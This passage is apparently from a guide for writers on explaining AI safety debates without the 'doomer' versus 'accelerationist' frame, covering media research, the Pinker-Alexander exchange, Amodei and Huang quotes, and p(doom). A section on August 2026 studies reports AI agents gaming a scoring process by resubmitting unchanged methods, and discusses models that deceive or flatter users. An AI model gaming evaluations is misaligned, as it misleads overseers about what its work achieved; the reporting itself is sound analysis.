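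A second defense is that conflict gets people involved. Media researchers say a news story has a "conflict frame" when it stresses disagreement between people or groups. Schuck, Vliegenthart and de Vreese, in *Who's Afraid of Conflict?* (2014), studied the effect of this frame on the 2009 European Parliament elections, in which only 43% of citizens voted. They reasoned that when an election seems remote, people learn from news of a fight that something is at stake and that they have a choice. AI policy probably seems remote to many people too.

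The researchers surveyed 22,806 people in 21 countries about a month before the vote and again just after it. They estimated how much conflict news each person took in by scoring outlets on the conflict in their election coverage and combining those scores with how often the person used each outlet. People who took in more conflict news were more likely to vote, even after the researchers accounted for what people had said beforehand about their voting plans.

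Fazekas and Larsen disputed this in *Media Content and Political Behavior in Observational Research* (2015). People who follow a lot of news see a lot of conflict, but also a lot of everything else. When Fazekas and Larsen applied the same method to news without conflict, they reached the same substantive conclusion. The original researchers replied that their result held up and that the critics had neglected the theory behind it. The exchange leaves it doubtful that conflict, rather than news in general, led people to vote.

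Even if the original result is right, it supports the two-camp frame less than it seems to. The researchers' measure of conflict included two or more sides to a problem, any disagreement, a personal attack, or one person blaming another. An article about Coxon's disagreement with Evan Hubinger over working at Anthropic would score well on that measure without placing anyone in a camp, so a writer can drop the camps and still cover the disagreement.

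Politicians may respond to conflict as well. Sevenans and Vliegenthart studied news coverage and parliamentary questions in Belgium and the Netherlands, over periods of 10 and 17 years. According to a summary from the Comparative Agendas Project, coverage had more influence on what members of parliament asked about when it stressed conflict. That is an advantage for someone trying to get a legislature to notice AI at all, though the finding doesn't show whether the questions were any good.

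The two-camp story may also polarize readers. *Will Conflict Tear Us Apart*, a study of news about European Union policy, starts from the hypothesis that messages containing conflicting viewpoints reinforce the attitudes people already hold and so can increase polarization. If that is right, a story about two camps might make people care more about AI but less willing to change their minds.

All of this evidence concerns insurance measures in California, European elections and questions in two parliaments rather than AI, so it can only suggest how the word "doomer" affects readers. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign readers to one of two versions of an article about an AI bill, one with the camp labels and one that states what each person wants. They could then ask readers what each person in the article believes, how much they trust that person and whether they want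 to know more. If the labeled version drew more interest and led to no more mistakes, the case for refusing the frame would be much weaker.

### Pinker and Alexander

The labels describe a real dispute, and in autumn 2026 two well-known writers argued about it in public. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. In one ending of "AI 2027", a forecast he co-wrote, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker has expressed doubts about such scenarios since 2018. On 20 September, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, Alexander challenged him to a debate.

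In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, complaining that formal debates "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy" and reward clever put-downs. He also called most "doomer scenarios" preposterous, while insisting that he was attacking an idea, not a person. That distinction is fair, but "doomer" is an awkward word for making it because it refers to a person.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that such debates are a bad way to find the truth. He wrote that he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonorable. The quarrel became more interesting when he turned to Pinker's arguments.

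Pinker thinks the frightening scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he only needs to claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human level. He added that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at poetry and forecasting, so intelligence is more like a single quantity than Pinker supposes.

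Alexander has a better record than Pinker on how capable AI would become. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", when chatbots could still get wrong whether someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. By the time Alexander replied, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But this doesn't make Alexander right that AI may kill everyone, which depends on what such systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

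Pinker returned to the subject in November with the essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), promising in the subtitle to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". A person can reject the forecasts of doom and still want the safety work, so the distinction is useful to anyone tempted by the two-camp frame. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) has Rand tell Alexander and Pinker that they both think AI is dangerous, both want it regulated and neither wants it banned. She complains that the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man".

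They are further apart than that. Robbins also has Rand report that Alexander wants limits on computing power and, if alignment research fails, a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Still, Pinker is not an accelerationist, so a reader introduced to him as the doomers' opponent would misjudge what he wants.

Refusing the frame can mislead readers too. A cautious writer might introduce Alexander as someone with "concerns about the long-term impact of AI", which is true but hides that he thinks AI could well kill everyone. The same goes for Hubinger. If an article presents everyone as holding a thoughtful position on a spectrum, readers won't learn that some well-informed people are badly frightened. "Doomer" at least conveys the fear, but a writer can convey it better in about a sentence by giving the person's estimate, the period it covers and what they want done.

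### When each choice is stronger

The two-camp frame works best when a story has two organized sides. The contest between rival political committees over American AI regulation is one such story, and a vote on a single bill can be another. Even then, readers learn more from the organizations' names than from "doomers" and "accelerationists". When a politician calls a bill's supporters doomers, the word is part of the news, and a reporter should quote it and say who used it.

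The case for labels is also stronger when the audience has almost no time and no prior interest. In a one-minute radio item, a familiar fight may hold a listener who would tune out a careful account. Campaigners have another reason to present two sides. If most people worry about AI but each thinks the worry is unusual, a vivid story of the public against a reckless industry could show them how many others agree. But it could also alienate people inside the AI companies whose help the campaigners need.

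Refusing the frame makes more sense when the audience has to use what it learns. Legislators choosing between bills need to know who supports which measures and why, and so do voters deciding which experts to trust. Refusing it also makes more sense among people who work on AI, since they might sort themselves into the two camps the story describes. Where "doomer" has become a partisan insult, using the word can alienate half the audience before the explanation starts.

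Audiences who already know the labels are harder to help, because correcting a stereotype usually means repeating it. Bristow and colleagues faced this problem in their own paper, so they placed a note above their description of the two stereotypes asking readers short of time to skip straight to the debunking.

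## How to explain AI safety without the two camps

Cutting the words "doomer" and "accelerationist" from a draft isn't enough, because "pessimists" and "optimists" can take over the same roles. It works better to build the explanation around a question that people answer differently. That takes six steps, with a decision to make at each:

1. Name the question in dispute. "Is AI dangerous?" is too vague, so pick something narrower, such as whether AI could cause human extinction this century or whether governments should be able to block a model's release.
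2. State each position as an answer to that question. If someone has never answered it, ask them or leave them out.
3. Identify people by their job and their claim. Decide whether their employer's interests matter here, and if you mention one person's interests, mention everyone's.
4. Say where opponents agree, provided the agreement is specific enough that somebody could reject it. A surprising validator is useful here.
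5. Report how views are spread as well as the extremes. Use a survey that asked your question, or admit that you know of none.
6. Use a label only if the person accepts it or you define it.

### Rewriting a line about Amodei and Huang

Euronews summarized its guide to "doomers" and "boosters" by contrasting Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warns that AI "could wipe out humanity", with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who "calls it nonsense". In July 2026, Huang told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI being the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". But he was rejecting the claim that AI is *going to* end humanity, while Amodei warns that it *could*, so strictly speaking both could be right.

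Huang has since gone further, putting the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) summarizes the same remark without the date, so a reader might think Huang had ruled out catastrophe forever. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a decade, so he and Huang aren't quite answering the same question either.

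Writers can also take a quotation from one argument and misapply it to another. At a conference on 10 September, Huang asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) shows that he was talking about cybersecurity firms with products to launch. A writer could easily misuse the line as his reply to people who fear extinction.

Amodei's statements also need dates, because quoting any one of them accurately could still give a misleading picture of what he wants now. In a 2025 interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. According to Tom's Guide, his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" calls it a mistake to pull the emergency brake on AI without concrete proof. By 13 September 2026, he was saying "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario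 Amodei* (2026).

Both men have answered one policy question, whether AI needs new laws. In June Amodei proposed a power to block or deter the release of any model found, in light of an outside assessment, to present unacceptable risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. Huang prefers existing laws to new AI regulation, as Revell reports. A rewrite could therefore read:

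> Does AI need new laws? Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds advanced AI, warns that the technology could wipe out humanity and wants a legal power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, says it is "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity and would rather rely on existing laws.

This is much longer than the original 16-word sentence. An editor with room for one line could write "Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a power to block dangerous AI models, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang prefers existing laws". That version has 18 words but leaves out the warning about extinction, which is probably what would have made people click.

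The rewrite skips the fourth step because it is hard to pin down what the two men agree on. Huang complained in January that gloomy messages scare people away from investments that make AI "safer", a remark quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). This suggests that he and Amodei both want safe AI, but almost everyone does. More specifically, both have argued against drastic action based on unproven fears. Huang told policymakers not to let "science fiction" drive policy, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), and Amodei's essay objected to the emergency brake. Amodei's later call to slow down complicates this point of agreement, so it belongs in a full article with room for the dates.

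The fifth step is also a problem. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers on how likely extremely bad outcomes were. They didn't ask whether anyone should have the power to block a model, so their figures don't belong here. The figures would help if the rewrite had kept Euronews's question about extinction.

### Whether to say "doomer"

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the word "doomer", mainly because it turns a belief into an identity. A person who thinks extinction is likely might change their mind when new evidence arrives, but calling them a "doomer" gives them, and everyone who isn't one, a side to be loyal to. People who dislike the word also object that mostly outsiders use it, often to mock, and that people disagree about what it means.

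It can refer to at least three views:

- AI could plausibly cause extinction, so it is worth making sacrifices to prevent it.
- AI will probably cause extinction, though people should still try to stop it.
- Extinction is inevitable and there is no point in trying.

Hubinger holds something like the first view and Eliezer Yudkowsky something like the second. Very few people hold the third view about AI, but "doomer" often has that meaning in arguments about climate change. Readers who know the word from those arguments may mistake Yudkowsky for a fatalist, even though he has spent years campaigning for a shutdown.

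People who use the word "doomer" reply that its critics must offer a replacement, because people worried about extinction run a well-funded political campaign and others need some way to refer to it. "AI safety" is too broad, since it covers people who test today's chatbots and never think about extinction. Yudkowsky's suggestion, "AI notkilleveryoneism", hasn't caught on. "AI pessimist" sounds neutral, but it would also cover people like Gina Helfrich, who criticize AI's present harms.

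A short name, defined once, is reasonable when the subject is a movement, because a reporter covering a campaign can't list every member's beliefs in each sentence. The case for a label is much weaker when the subject is one person. "Hubinger, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade" is clumsier than "the doomer Hubinger", but you have to check what he thinks to write it.

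By this standard, a writer can call Emmett Shear a "doomer" because he used the word for himself, as long as the writer includes his qualification that he meant it only about building human-level AI. The writer shouldn't call Amodei a doomer in their own voice, but can quote Huang if Huang calls him one.

### Whether to say "p(doom)"

*Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay addressed to people who want to reduce the risk, argues against using p(doom) as well. A person's p(doom) looks more precise than a label, but it can refer to different probabilities. It might be the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, or within two hundred. It might also be the chance of dying *if* someone builds superintelligence, which leaves out how likely anyone is to build it. People who disagree about one of these probabilities may agree about the others.

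In a reader's reply to the essay, Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take control away from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom, so she puts the chance of doom at 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5%, and he adds that building AI is worth the risk. They disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify losing control, which evidence about AI's capabilities wouldn't settle, but their numbers make it look like they disagree about what will happen.

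The essay also argues that most people rarely hear explicit probabilities in conversation, so attaching a strange-sounding number to a strange-sounding claim gives them an excuse to dismiss both. Campaigners warned the public about nuclear war and asteroids without leading with percentages. The essay recommends phrases for a general audience like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology".

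The author bases that advice on experience of arguing on Twitter and describes the essay as speculative. Another reader objected that if you just call AI "risky", someone will answer that every technology is risky and we're still here. That answer is hard to rebut without saying how big the risk from AI is.

It is better to report the number without the term "p(doom)". "She thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" needs no jargon, and it gives the outcome and the date that "a p(doom) of 10%" leaves out. If someone won't say what outcome and date they mean, their number probably isn't worth reporting.

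### Answering "Are you a doomer?"

In a live interview, asking for a definition of "doomer" sounds evasive, and saying "I don't like labels" uses up time on the label. It is better to work out what the interviewer wants to know and answer that. For most audiences, the question will be whether you think AI is going to kill everyone.

Someone who does think so should say it as plainly as Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kaste (2025) introduced him to NPR's audience as saying that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. A speaker with similar views might answer:

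> Yes, I think AI will probably kill us. If companies use anything like today's methods to build machines much smarter than people, I expect everyone to die. We can still avoid this, because nobody has built those machines yet. I want governments to agree that nobody will build them until we know how to control them.

The third sentence is for listeners who take "doomer" to mean "fatalist". Cutting the second sentence would make the speaker sound more moderate than they are.

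A speaker who thinks extinction unlikely might say:

> No, I think we'll probably be all right. I'd say there's about a one in fifty chance that AI kills most people this century, which is still far too high. So I want independent experts to test the most powerful systems before companies release them. You don't need to believe in the end of the world to want that, because these systems already make mistakes that hurt people.

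The number is only an example, and speakers should give their own or none. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched could drop the second sentence and keep the rest, because the case for testing doesn't depend on it. This speaker should avoid saying "I'm not a doomer, but", which reassures the audience by implying that more worried people are cranks. It also makes the next worried guest's job harder.

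### Two findings from August 2026

Two studies from August 2026 bear on how much safety research AI can do by itself, a question the two-camp frame doesn't address.

The first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave AI agents ten common faults to fix in small models that anyone can download. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain the model, tested them, read one another's results and tried again. For all ten faults, their top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

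The agents also beat human researchers, though Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to come up with a method, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven faults the people tackled. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

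The second study, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested how well AI models judge research. It showed them 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other experienced researchers would match it an estimated 77% of the time.

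Those choices are an imperfect answer key. They came from ten researchers, and the benchmark includes only pairs where one of them was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. When the researchers first rated proposals alone, they agreed about which was better only 53% of the time, even though a two-camp story would probably put all ten on the same side. Some had misread a proposal, while others expected different things of future AI systems or gave different weight to novelty and importance.

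For a general audience, the two results fit in one paragraph:

AI can already do some of the work of making AI safer. In one study, AI agents found ways to make small models less deceptive and less likely to flatter their users, and standard tests could measure the improvement. AI is worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In another study, the best model matched an experienced researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

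The headlines "AI beats human safety experts" for the first study and "AI can't be trusted with safety" for the second would be equally misleading. If there is room for one more sentence, it should explain why the difference matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, AI could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't, and a high score on ten measurable faults can't rule that out.

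### How refusing the frame goes wrong

A writer who drops the two camps may start to treat the middle as correct by default. If one expert puts the risk at 0% and another at almost 100%, that doesn't make 50% a sensible estimate. You can check for this mistake by imagining that an expert had said something more extreme. If your conclusion would shift, you are averaging opinions rather than weighing reasons. Calling a position "balanced" or "measured" without giving evidence for it is another warning sign.

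Another mistake is to replace the two camps with a long list of camps. In a September guide for NPR, McQue rightly said that the debate isn't between two opposing sides, and a longer list does include people the two-camp frame leaves out. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), for example, includes people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes as well as those who fear the far future. But readers have to remember each added faction. Fortune (2023), after describing "at least three extremes", conceded that a merely polarized debate might be easier to follow.

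Longer lists of factions have the same weakness as short ones, because people still don't stay in the groups you assign them to. ITPro Today warned in its 2023 guide that the groups were fairly fluid and that insiders sometimes disagreed on basic definitions. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, which began as a talk for new AI journalists, gives the example of an AI bill that put Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, on the same side as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. A map of the tribes can help a reporter who will cover AI for years understand alliances and funding, but someone listening to a five-minute explanation of that bill would learn more from the reasons Bannon and Warren each gave for their position. An explanation doesn't need a faction if removing it wouldn't change any answer to your question.

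Caution can also soften a view that its holder states bluntly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September that there is a "meaningful risk" of people losing control of AI very soon, in a way that would be "catastrophic and irreversible", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Writing that Christiano "has raised questions about oversight" would be polite but badly misleading. The headline slightly overstates his view, since losing control of AI needn't mean extinction. Huang thinks the prediction of extinction is nonsense, so saying he has "a more optimistic outlook" would also be misleading. Before publishing a summary of someone's view, it helps to ask whether that person would endorse it.

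The hardest mistake to notice is replacing the two camps with a new pair. Freethink's essay did this with its optimists and doomsayers. People who dislike the labels can do it too, by contrasting nuanced experts with tribal ones. Writers can test a draft by replacing its two groups with "doomers" and "accelerationists". If the draft still makes sense, it still divides people into the same two camps.
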